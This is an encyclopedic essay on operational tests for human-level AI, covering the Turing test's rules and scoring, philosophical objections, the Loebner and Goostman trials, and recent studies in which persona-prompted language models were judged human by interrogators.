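# Operational tests for human-level AI: the Turing test, the coffee test, the employment test and the remote-worker test

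## Operational tests and the idea of human-level AI

An operational test for human-level artificial intelligence replaces a vague question, such as whether a machine can think, with a procedure that has a stated pass mark. The tester compares what the machine does with that mark, and does not have to define intelligence first or look inside the machine. Human-level AI loosely means AI that can do what people can do across a wide range of tasks, and the tests try to make that idea more precise. Many authors use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for the same idea or one close to it.

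The oldest of these tests is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. A machine passes if people who question it in writing cannot reliably tell it from a human. In the coffee test, a robot must go into a house it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test, which machines pass if they can do the jobs that people do for pay. The remote-worker test narrows this to the work of an employee who does everything through a computer. Other proposals require a machine to earn a university degree or make money, and some combine several tasks in one test.

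### Why behaviour and not a definition

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) started from the question "Can machines think?" If the meaning of "think" lies in how people commonly use the word, an opinion poll could answer the question, which he thought absurd. So he replaced the question with a game whose outcome anyone could observe.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. It then examines the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on task performance. It failed under three other kinds, which use ranked levels of capability, psychologists' test batteries, and efficiency at learning new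 skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions because there was not enough evidence about replaced labour, and a sixth position rejects yes-or-no verdicts. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but the example shows that the verdict can depend on the definition even when the evidence stays the same.

The word "operational" comes from physics. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he had to devise new ways to measure them. In 1927 he proposed that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations by which we measure it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman accepted the awkward consequence that length by ruler and length by timing a beam of light are strictly two concepts, which may share a name only if they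 give the same numbers wherever both methods work. By that standard, it is doubtful that "human-level" names a single concept, because holding a conversation and making a cup of coffee are very different operations and a machine may well manage one without the other.

Few people now hold the strict doctrine. One problem is that it allows circular definitions. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what an intelligence test measures. This is a tautology, as noted in a Lancaster University account of operationalism. Under his definition, nobody could sensibly ask whether an intelligence test was any good. Tests for human-level AI need a weaker reading, in which passing is evidence of an ability that exists apart from the test. People can then argue about how good that evidence is, which psychologists call the question of construct validity.

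### Tests and benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks, usually used to rank AI systems against one another. Hernández-Orallo's OECD chapter, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, describes benchmarks as collections of task examples on which AI developers try to raise their scores. *The Turing Test* (Proudfoot, 2024) contrasts them with Turing's procedure, an open conversation that compares the machine with a human being.

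A benchmark can become an operational test if someone ties a claim about human level to a particular score. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues did this in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They adapted the test batteries that psychologists use on people, gave equal weight to ten areas such as reasoning, memory and vision, and took a score of 100% to mean AGI.

A known weakness of fixed tasks is that a system can do well on them without the ability they are meant to test. The Winograd Schema Challenge, for example, asks what a pronoun refers to. In a question of this type, Booth shoots Lincoln "because he was defenseless", and the machine must work out who was defenseless. Hector Levesque, who devised the challenge, expected that only a system with common sense could answer. Hernández-Orallo reports that several systems then did very well by exploiting word order and other statistical patterns in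 how people had written the questions. Researchers built a much larger set to replace it, and new language systems soon scored well on that too.

An interrogator or an unfamiliar kitchen is harder to prepare for than a fixed list of tasks, because the system can't know in advance what it will be asked or what it will find. But these tests measure ability less precisely. Two interrogators will ask different questions, and a robot that copes in one kitchen may have been given an easy one.

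### Which humans?

The newsletter post *Beyond the Turing Test* uses drawing to illustrate the difficulty of defining "human level". The average person can barely draw, a career artist draws well, and Leonardo drew better than either. A machine that draws better than the average person but worse than a career artist is above or below human level depending on which of them it is compared with.

One common choice for comparison is the ordinary adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes giving the same tasks, instructions and tools to the machine and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system that beats the sample's median on all ten of the paper's mental faculties, such as attention and reasoning, matches at least half of those people on each one.

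Another choice is the expert. "Levels of AGI", an earlier DeepMind scale, has an "Expert" level, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives its threshold as the 90th percentile of skilled adults. The word "skilled" makes this threshold much higher. Someone who beats nine in ten working translators is far better than someone who beats nine in ten adults at translation, because most adults cannot translate at all.

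The third choice is whoever an employer could hire. OpenAI's charter, which *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) quotes, defines AGI by the ability to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Beyond the Turing Test* likewise compares the machine with the person who normally does the task. That person is usually better at it than average, since people tend to choose work they are good at and then practise it for years.

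*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that "human-level" cannot define AGI, because people differ too much in education, culture and access to tools, there is no agreed way to add up their abilities, and nobody has fixed how much time or equipment the standard human gets. This seems largely right as an objection to a universal definition. It is a weaker objection to a test, whose designer can choose and name a comparison group and let others dispute the choice. But it does mean that "human-level" is shorthand, and that a pass on any test should be reported with the comparison group used. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) largely agrees, calling the human level "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold".

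### What a pass or a fail can prove

A condition is sufficient for human-level AI if every system that meets it is human-level. It is necessary if every human-level system meets it. People often confuse the two when discussing these tests, which makes the results seem to contradict each other.

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce language, such as the GPT, Claude and LLaMA models. A language model that conversed in writing so well that nobody could tell it from a person would pass the Turing test, but without arms it would fail the coffee test. It would count as human-level if good conversation were sufficient, but not if making coffee were necessary, so these two claims cannot both be true.

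Turing considered it an advantage of his game that it draws "a fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities, and he saw no reason to penalise a machine for lacking a body like ours. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out motor skills, because they want to measure only mental abilities. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) takes physical ability more seriously and offers the coffee test as the equivalent of Turing's for a machine with a body.

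Proudfoot explains that Turing claimed only that success in his game is sufficient for thinking. A machine might think in some quite inhuman way and fail. Turing pointed out that a man pretending to be a computer would also do badly, since his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, and nobody would conclude that he could not think. Even the claim of sufficiency is disputed. Stuart Shieber's *The Turing test as interactive proof* describes a conventional wisdom among philosophers that the test is hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition, but also a strong sense that only orneriness would lead us to deny intelligence to a machine that had passed a full-scale version.

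Nilsson, by contrast, treats the employment test as a necessary condition. In a passage that Adams and colleagues quote, he wrote that real human-level AI "would necessarily imply" that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. Passing the test would not prove that human-level AI had arrived, because thousands of separate programs, each good at one job, might do the work between them. Nilsson saw this, and argued for building general-purpose systems that could learn the jobs. Adams and colleagues call the loophole the "big switch statement", meaning many narrow programs behind a simple selector.

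Chess shows how people can wrongly treat success at one task as sufficient for human-level AI. *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, reports that in 1958 the AI pioneer Allen Newell and his co-authors thought whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. It also cites the mathematician I. J. Good, who as late as 1976 expected a program of grandmaster strength to bring us very close to machine "ultra-intelligence". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could do nothing else without substantial reprogramming.

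Able people misjudged this because, among humans, strength at one hard mental task is a fair guide to competence at related ones, and we make that inference without noticing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in *Beyond the Turing Test*, says the inference fails completely for an AI program, whose competence may be narrow in a way that no person's is.

### Five choices in the design of a test

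Two tests with the same name can give opposite results for the same machine, usually because they differ in who judges, which humans the machine is compared with, how long the test lasts, how much help the machine gets from its operators, and what counts as a pass. Adams and colleagues warn that when designers leave these conditions vague, they may produce a convincing demonstration that other researchers cannot repeat or compare with their own results.

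The judge matters most when the verdict depends on an impression. ELIZA, a program from the mid-1960s, used a few stock phrases and otherwise repeated people's own words back to them, yet some users reportedly believed they were talking to a person. *Beyond the Turing Test* concludes that a robust Turing test needs an examiner with some expertise who is really trying to expose the machine. The coffee test depends less on the judge because it is easy to see whether the machine has made coffee.

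The choice of humans can affect a test's difficulty as well as the meaning of "human-level". Proudfoot notes that the organisers of a Turing test with a human competitor can make the machine's task easier or harder by varying that competitor's age or command of the language.

Proudfoot observes that Turing never said the game must have a time limit. MIRI expected the conditions for the $100,000 Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs, to include a 30-minute conversation. *Beyond the Turing Test* argues that any chat between strangers is too short, because the questions that matter at work depend on context that an employee picks up over months. It suggests using projects that would take a skilled person hours, days or longer.

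Help is harder to define, partly because it is often unclear what counts as part of the machine. A language model works from a prompt, the text it receives as input, which can include standing instructions from whoever runs the test. The same model may answer like a courteous assistant under one prompt and like a bored student who cannot spell under another, so changing the prompt can give the interrogator a different opponent.

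Engineers can also build a model into an agent, an AI system that completes a task by taking many steps on its own, using tools or a computer. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find no standard definition, and note that OpenAI emphasizes independence while Anthropic emphasizes the model's control over its own process and tools. A model and a prompt are enough for a chat, but a week of office work requires an agent. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use. They concede that the intelligence we credit to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

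A machine can get help directly from people during a test or from preparation beforehand. In Adams and colleagues' version of the coffee test, the robot may ask the householder questions, but nobody may physically help it. As an example of preparation, MIRI cites Google's self-driving car, which relied on high-precision maps of almost every road and parking lot in the country. A scientist in the 1960s imagining a self-driving car might not have thought to forbid such maps.

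Proposals also differ on the pass mark. Burnell and colleagues distinguish a system above the human median on every faculty from one at the 99th percentile on every faculty, and either level could serve as the pass mark. Nilsson, in a passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*, suggested measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do, but did not set a fraction as the pass mark. Even the Turing test has several pass marks. MIRI expected the Loebner Prize to require that a program fool half the judges, while several accounts draw on a forecast of Turing's and require only three in ten.

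## The imitation game as Turing proposed it

### The rules

Turing's paper begins with a parlour game that involves no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and must work out which is which. They exchange typed messages so that their voices don't reveal the answer. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. If asked about the length of his hair, he might reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the real woman, but this doesn't help, because the man can say the same.

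A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman, and he proposes this question to replace "Can machines think?"

Turing is not consistent about whom the machine should imitate. Some commentators read him literally, so that the machine takes over the man's task and poses as a woman. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited a 2004 reprint of the paper, thinks this reading unlikely, because Turing later gives part B to a man and in 1952 said that the machine has to pretend to be a man. Bernardo Gonçalves, in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), finds versions in which the machine imitates a woman, a man, a human being or even a different machine. Most people now have in mind a three-party test, in which the interrogator questions a human and a machine together and says which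 is the human. Turing called both hidden parties "witnesses".

Turing allowed only digital computers to play the game. He argued that this excludes less than it seems to, because a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that works by moving between distinct states. So instead of examining one design after another, we can ask whether a single digital computer, given more storage, more speed and a suitable program, could play A's part.

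### What the interrogator can ask

The interrogator may raise any subject, and Turing gives a few examples. When the interrogator requests a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the witness declines and says it never could write poetry. The interrogator then asks it to add 34957 to 70764. It waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing explains later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes, since perfect arithmetic would expose it. The interrogator next sets a chess problem, and after fifteen seconds the witness answers with a checkmating move.

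From these examples Turing concluded that questions and answers could introduce "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". Typed messages can test poetry, sums and chess, and the interrogator can switch between them without warning, so a program built for one subject struggles when the subject changes.

In Turing's best example, the interrogator explores a single subject in more depth, a sonnet by the witness that begins, like Shakespeare's, by comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator then gets the witness to agree that Mr Pickwick is a reminder of Christmas, and observes that Christmas is a winter's day. The witness answers that "a winter's day"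 means a typical one. Each question depends on the previous answer, and the witness needs an ear for metre, some knowledge of Dickens and a sense of what people find flattering to answer them all. Turing compared this to an oral examination, which shows whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

Keith Gunderson objected in 1964 that success in the game is only one accomplishment. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* replies that nobody can converse well without many abilities that are useful elsewhere. That seems right for a long and searching interrogation, but less convincing for a short chat, in which few of those abilities come up. Typed questions also cannot test hands and senses, and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad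 later proposed a Total Turing Test to include them.

### Copeland's scoring rule

Turing never explicitly states the pass mark. Copeland infers it from Turing's question about whether the interrogator will err "as often" in the two versions of the game. On his reading, the machine passes if interrogators make at least as many mistakes with it as they do with the man in the game between a man and a woman. If interrogators choose wrongly in 30 of 100 games against men posing as women, for example, a machine must mislead them in at least 30 of 100 games to pass. Proudfoot reads the rule the same way in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*.

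One advantage of this rule is that the machine does not have to be a better impostor than a person. But the pass mark depends on how skilled the men are. Gifted impostors could push the interrogator's error rate towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing, while a poor program could match clumsy ones. It is also not obvious why a man's success in passing for a woman should set the standard for a machine passing for human. Presumably it is because both have to answer questions about a life they have not led, but this is only an analogy.

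Applying the rule requires running both games under the same conditions. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), which follows Copeland, did this. Others prefer a fixed pass mark. Stuart Shieber, in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), required that judges do no better than chance at identifying the computer. Proudfoot's encyclopedia article on the test also describes accounts in which the machine must do better than chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human.

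### The 70% prediction

Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play so well that, after five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would identify the machine correctly at most 70% of the time. That 70% is the number most often quoted from the paper. He thought this would take about 10⁹ binary digits of storage (125 megabytes), roughly 6,000 times the capacity he gave for the Manchester computer of the day.

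Many accounts turn Turing's forecast into a pass mark, saying that a machine passes if it fools 30% of interrogators in five minutes. That would be an odd pass mark, because an interrogator who is right 70% of the time, rather than the 50% expected from guessing, can still tell the machine from the person fairly well. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats the percentage and the length of the conversation as settings that anyone running the test can change, and that Turing fixed only for his forecast.

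In favor of this version, *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* points out that Turing connects it more directly than any other with a future experiment, and it is also the most fully specified. But an experiment can check a forecast of partial success without making partial success the goal.

Turing's remarks two years later also count against the common reading. In January 1952 the BBC broadcast *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. According to Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. That means 2052 at the earliest, half a century after the date in the 1950 paper. Turing may have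 been making two separate forecasts, one for a machine that often gets through five minutes with an average interrogator and one for a machine that can withstand any questioning. That seems likelier than that he had become more cautious.

### The jury version of 1952

In the broadcast Turing also replaced the single interrogator with a jury, whose members question one witness at a time and say whether it is human. This is a two-party test. Each jury has to judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes the witness really is a man. To pass, the machine must fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury, but Turing gave no figure.

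He saw a risk in this arrangement. Proudfoot notes that jurors who fear the embarrassment of mistaking a machine for a human might answer "machine" every time, "without proper consideration". Including some real men helps, because a juror who always says "machine" will be wrong about all of them. The three-party game avoids the problem more directly, because the interrogator has to name one of the two witnesses as the human and gains nothing by suspecting both.

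Turing wanted jurors who were not experts on machines. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) traces this to a 1948 report in which Turing wrote that we have little temptation to imagine intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. An engineer who knows how the program works might therefore refuse to call it intelligent whatever it did. However, leaving experts out also excludes the people most likely to know which questions would expose the machine.

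### Early trials

Turing wrote that one could use a number of interrogators and compile statistics on how often they were right. He did not think the computers of 1950 were worth testing, but he wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. Gonçalves therefore goes a little too far in holding that Turing meant the game as a thought experiment. Gonçalves also holds that the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky never considered running it.

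In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues reported tests of PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoia. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of interviews could not reliably tell the program from real patients. But a paranoid patient may well be evasive or answer a harmless question with an accusation, so replies that would otherwise have given the program away fit the role.

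The entrepreneur Hugh Loebner founded the Loebner Prize, which ran from 1991 to 2019. A program called PC Therapist won the first three contests. In 1991 it fooled half of the judges, though each entrant that year was limited to one topic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the programs of the 1990s were easy to detect with questions that were not very subtle, and their developers were trying only to win the small annual prize for best entry. In 1995 Minsky publicly urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize, save himself some money" and spare everyone the annual publicity.

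The best-known claim from this period that a program had passed the test came from an event that the University of Reading organised on 7 June 2014. The program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. According to Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014), thirty judges held five-minute typed conversations with humans and machines, and a program would pass if they mistook it for a human more than 30% of the time. Goostman reached 33%, and the organisers announced that it had passed.

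Critics rejected this for several reasons, the strongest being that the organisers had used Turing's forecast as the pass mark. Shieber pointed out that judges identified the program correctly almost 70% of the time, whereas they would have done no better than chance if it had been indistinguishable from a person. Under Copeland's rule, the 33% can't be interpreted until someone measures how often men posing as women fool the same judges.

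The trial was also too small to show even that Turing's forecast had come true. If ten of thirty judges are fooled, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in six to one in two, given the usual margin of error.

In *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll*, Harnad argued that a machine should have to be indistinguishable from a real pen-pal over a lifetime, and quoted Turing's remark that a Gallup poll would be absurd. A longer test is a reasonable demand, but the quotation does not support it, because Turing was dismissing a poll on what "think" means and was willing to count interrogators' verdicts.

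Critics also pointed out that the persona of a young foreigner excused the program's odd replies, much as paranoia had excused PARRY's. But the persona did not break Turing's rules. He said in 1952 that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". Proudfoot takes these tricks to include posing as a foreigner with a limited grasp of the local culture, though she agrees that Goostman did not pass.

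### Objections that Turing answered

Turing devotes nearly half of the 1950 paper to answering nine objections. Several are reasons to doubt that a machine could ever do well in the game, which is a separate question from whether doing well would show anything.

One objection Turing considered comes from mathematical logic. He had proved that for any digital computer there are questions it will answer wrongly or never answer, and some people concluded that the human mind must be superior. Turing replied that nobody had shown the human mind to be free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers too. Another objection goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing answered that machines often surprised him. He also proposed building a program like a child's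 mind and then educating it, so that its makers would not have to write out everything it could do.

Jefferson raised the objection that bears on the test itself. He said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that by this standard the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same is true of other people. Instead of arguing about this with everyone we meet, he wrote, we have "the polite convention that everyone thinks". His reply included the conversation about the winter's day, and he doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could defend its sonnet so well.

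### Block's machine that looks up its answers

Later critics have mostly accepted that a machine might pass and asked what would follow. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that passing is not sufficient for intelligence. A test with a time limit allows only a finite number of typed conversations. Block imagined programmers writing down and storing every one in which the machine's side reads like the replies of a sensible person. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass, but Block concluded that it has the intelligence of a toaster. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had made the same point more briefly in 1956.

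Nobody could build a machine that passes the test by looking up its answers in a table. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a calculation by Drew McDermott that a table for a conversation of fifty exchanges would need about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries, whereas the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Copeland therefore replies that the argument refutes a claim Turing did not make. A single imaginable counterexample would refute a definition of thinking as success in the game, but Turing offered only a criterion for real machines.

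A few philosophers reply instead that the machine would have some intelligence, since it does process information, though very inefficiently. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's defect is in its use of language, not its inner workings. This argument has some appeal. A table finished last year may contain every possible remark about this morning's weather, but the machine has no way to pick the true one.

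Copeland's reply seems sufficient for Turing's purposes, but it leaves a gap that the Stanford Encyclopedia acknowledges. Even if nobody can cheat with a lookup table, someone might still cheat in a more efficient way. How much a pass proves about a real machine therefore depends partly on how else good conversation can be produced, which is an engineering question that a thought experiment cannot settle.

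### Searle's Chinese room

In a 1980 paper, John Searle also denied that passing is sufficient, but his argument applied to any machine that works by running a program. He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules, which identify the symbols only by their shapes, and passes back other symbols in reply. The rules are so good that the people outside think a native speaker wrote the replies, yet Searle does not understand a word of Chinese. He argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

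The usual answer is that Searle is only part of the system. Nobody expects a single component of a computer to understand the conversation, and perhaps the understanding belongs to the whole system of Searle, the rules and the symbols. Searle responded that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the answer say that the memorised program might understand Chinese even if Searle did not. The two sides reach a stalemate here because each relies on an intuition that the other does not share.

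The impracticality of Searle's room harms his argument less than the size of Block's table harms Block's. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes an estimate by the physicist Frank Tipler that a person simulating a brain by hand would have to take down, read and put back 100 million books in 100 seconds, which would need the power of 300 million large nuclear plants. But a computer can quickly run a program that would take a man centuries, and Searle claims that the computer would understand no more than the man does.

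Turing's reply to Jefferson is the better answer here, though only a partial one. We judge from other people's behavior that they understand us, and it is fair to ask why a machine that behaves the same way should have to meet a higher standard. One reason is that we know other people have brains like our own, which makes the polite convention easier to justify for people than for machines. Searle's argument shows that someone can accept a pass as evidence and deny that the machine understands without contradicting themselves, but it does not show that the evidence is worthless.

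### French and the human way of life

Robert French made almost the opposite complaint in 1990, arguing that the test is too hard because nothing could pass it without having experienced the world as people do. He accepted that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but argued that a highly intelligent machine could still fail by revealing that it isn't human.

French thought an interrogator could expose a machine with questions that draw on associations people pick up without noticing. The interrogator might ask whether "Flugblogs" is a good name for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" for a child's teddy bear, or how a pen rates as a weapon compared with a grand piano as a wheelbarrow. French expected people of the same culture to agree closely on the answers, and a machine to have no way of working them out. He also suggested measuring reaction times. People recognise a word faster when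 they have just seen a related one, so an interrogator who knew the normal delays could check whether the witness showed the same pattern.

Reaction times are the weakest part of French's argument. Turing put the witnesses in another room with a teleprinter to hide such clues, and the organisers of a test can disguise the delays. People may also agree less about made-up names than French supposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia article reports that one of its authors thinks "Flugly" would be a terrible name for a teddy bear. Few interrogators would think of such questions. If a machine can learn, it may also be able to acquire these associations as children do.

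Language models have made this last reply much stronger. Although none of them has had a childhood, they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which contains many traces of people's associations. Gonçalves thinks such models can now pass the test. French could still be right about an expert interrogator who brings ratings collected from real people, but an average interrogator would not have them.

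His general point, that an intelligent machine might fail, is sound, and Turing had already conceded it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the simpler example of a machine that refuses to lie, which would lose as soon as the interrogator asked whether it was a machine. A chatbot that always admits to being an AI would lose the same way, however capable it was.

### The charge that the test rewards deception

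The machine's task in the game is to mislead someone, and many critics think this is a poor goal for research. If simple tricks are enough to mislead an interrogator, then passing is not sufficient for intelligence. If an honest machine must fail, then passing is not necessary for intelligence. Only the first objection threatens the test, since Turing never disputed that an intelligent machine could fail it.

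Gonçalves answers that Turing ruled out simple tricks. He traces the confusion to Joseph Weizenbaum, the author of ELIZA, who wanted to find out how little a program needed to appear intelligent, whereas Turing wanted to know whether a machine could learn to converse. Gonçalves even says that a machine qualifies for the test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. His main evidence is a 1951 radio talk in which Turing said it would be easy to choose a machine's experiences so that they automatically gave it a structure planned in advance. Turing called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine.

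The talk shows that Turing cared about learning, but the stricter rule is hard to find in the 1950 paper, which describes a machine "programmed for playing the game" that makes arithmetic mistakes to confuse the interrogator. In 1952, after the talk, Turing permitted the machine to use all sorts of tricks. He seems to have hoped that machines would succeed through education but not to have required it, and an interrogator at a teleprinter could not have enforced such a requirement.

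A better defence is that Turing's interrogator, unlike ELIZA's users, is trying to catch a machine out. The interrogator knows that one of the witnesses is a machine, can ask anything, and has a human witness who is trying to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the machine would have to withstand this questioning over many games, and that the gimmicks of the Loebner contestants reflect badly on the contest, not on Turing's proposal. This defence works best when the conversation is long. Goostman's pose as a Ukrainian boy can explain away a few strange replies, but after an hour the interrogator will have collected many more, and will probably have tested the pose by asking about Ukraine.

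## Controlled Turing tests that language models passed

The Reading trial of 2014 used thirty judges, and nobody checked how hard they were trying to catch the machines. Researchers have since run Turing tests on language models with far more people, usually with random assignment and a weak program included to check the interrogators' effort. Several models have passed under these conditions, though some pass marks were stricter than others.

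### Two-party tests

In 2023 AI21 Labs, an Israeli AI company, released an online game in which players chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. The bots were language models, including GPT-4, playing invented characters. Jannai, Meron and colleagues reported in *Human or Not?* (2023) that more than 1.5 million people played in the first month. They guessed correctly in 68% of games overall, 73% of games with a human and 60% of games with a bot.

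Jannai and colleagues compared the 68% with Turing's forecast of at most 70%. The 60% is the better comparison, because the 68% includes games with no machine in them. But the players had less than half the time that Turing allowed. They also had to keep each message under 100 characters and send it within 20 seconds, so each side usually sent only four or five messages. The players had no fixed roles either. Many pretended to be bots for fun, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in the human players' messages.

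The designers had told some of the bots to misspell words, which helped them pass as human. When players commented on spelling in a chat with a bot, they correctly identified it as a bot only 55% of the time. That rate fell to 52% for bots that used vulgar language.

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego (UCSD), used a stricter design, in which interrogators had five minutes and no other role, and ELIZA served as a baseline. They built 45 machine witnesses from GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 by varying the prompt and settings, and analysed 4,730 games that members of the public played on a website. The best prompt told GPT-4 to be young and "kind of sassy", to type mostly in lowercase and to be bad at maths. Interrogators judged this version human in 49.7% of 855 games, compared with 66%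 for real people and 22% for ELIZA.

With the worst prompt, the same model scored only 6%, though in just 18 games. GPT-4 scored 21%, no better than ELIZA, with a prompt that Jannai and colleagues had published. That suggests their two-minute limit had helped their bots a good deal.

The best of many prompts may have won partly by luck, so it needs a fresh test. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) tried an adapted version of the winning prompt on 500 new people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played one game. The researchers preregistered the study, putting their hypotheses on record beforehand. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%.

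Jones and Bergen concluded that GPT-4 had passed. They thought the 30% mark derived from Turing's forecast was arbitrary and used 50% instead, reasoning that at that rate interrogators do no better than chance at identifying the machine. But in a two-party test, a machine is indistinguishable from a person when interrogators call it human as often as they call people human, and that rate need not be 50%. Interrogators called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and people human 67% of the time, a statistically significant difference. If half the witnesses had been GPT-4 and half had been people, interrogators would have been right about 57% of the time, slightly better than chance.

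GPT-4o, a newer model, did better by this standard. The published version of the same study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), added an experiment with students. GPT-4o, using the same prompt, reached 77%, and the human witnesses reached 71%.

### The three-party study

A three-party test is probably harder for the machine because the interrogator compares it directly with a person. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human, and it should be 50% if the two are indistinguishable. In earlier three-party studies, interrogators correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, only one participant misidentified the model.

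Jones and Bergen (2026) obtained a very different result in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They released a first version in March 2025, and the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the full paper in May 2026. They recruited 126 UCSD psychology students and then repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific. Each participant played four games as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators saw the two conversations on a split screen and had up to five minutes before choosing. The median conversation had eight messages.

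OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B each played with two prompts. The "no-persona" prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the rules, some recent news and facts that the human players would know, such as their pay. The persona prompt also told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. GPT-4o played only without a persona, and ELIZA served as a check on the interrogators.

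After exclusions there were 1,023 games. The table gives the number that each machine won.

| Machine witness | Students | Online participants | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107 (69.2%) | 111 of 147 (75.5%) | 185 of 254 (72.8%) |
| LLaMA, persona | 49 of 108 (45.4%) | 90 of 139 (64.7%) | 139 of 247 (56.3%) |
| LLaMA, no persona | 14 of 53 (26.4%) | 33 of 70 (47.1%) | 47 of 123 (38.2%) |
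| GPT-4.5, no persona | 18 of 65 (27.7%) | 32 of 76 (42.1%) | 50 of 141 (35.5%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18.3%) | 20 of 73 (27.4%) | 31 of 133 (23.3%) |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 18 of 71 (25.4%) | 27 of 125 (21.6%) |

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of 254 games (73%), 74 against students and 111 against online participants. A win meant that an interrogator who could compare it directly with a real person picked the machine as the human.

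GPT-4o's low score does not mean it was a much weaker player than GPT-4.5. Without a persona, neither model did significantly better than ELIZA, and GPT-4o had done very well in the two-party test with a persona.

### Why beating 50% is stronger evidence than matching it

Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing unless its win rate was significantly below 50%, meaning so low that random guessing by interrogators would rarely produce it. A model therefore passes when the experiment fails to show that interrogators beat chance. This is a weaker standard than showing that they performed at chance, and almost any machine would meet it in a small enough experiment.

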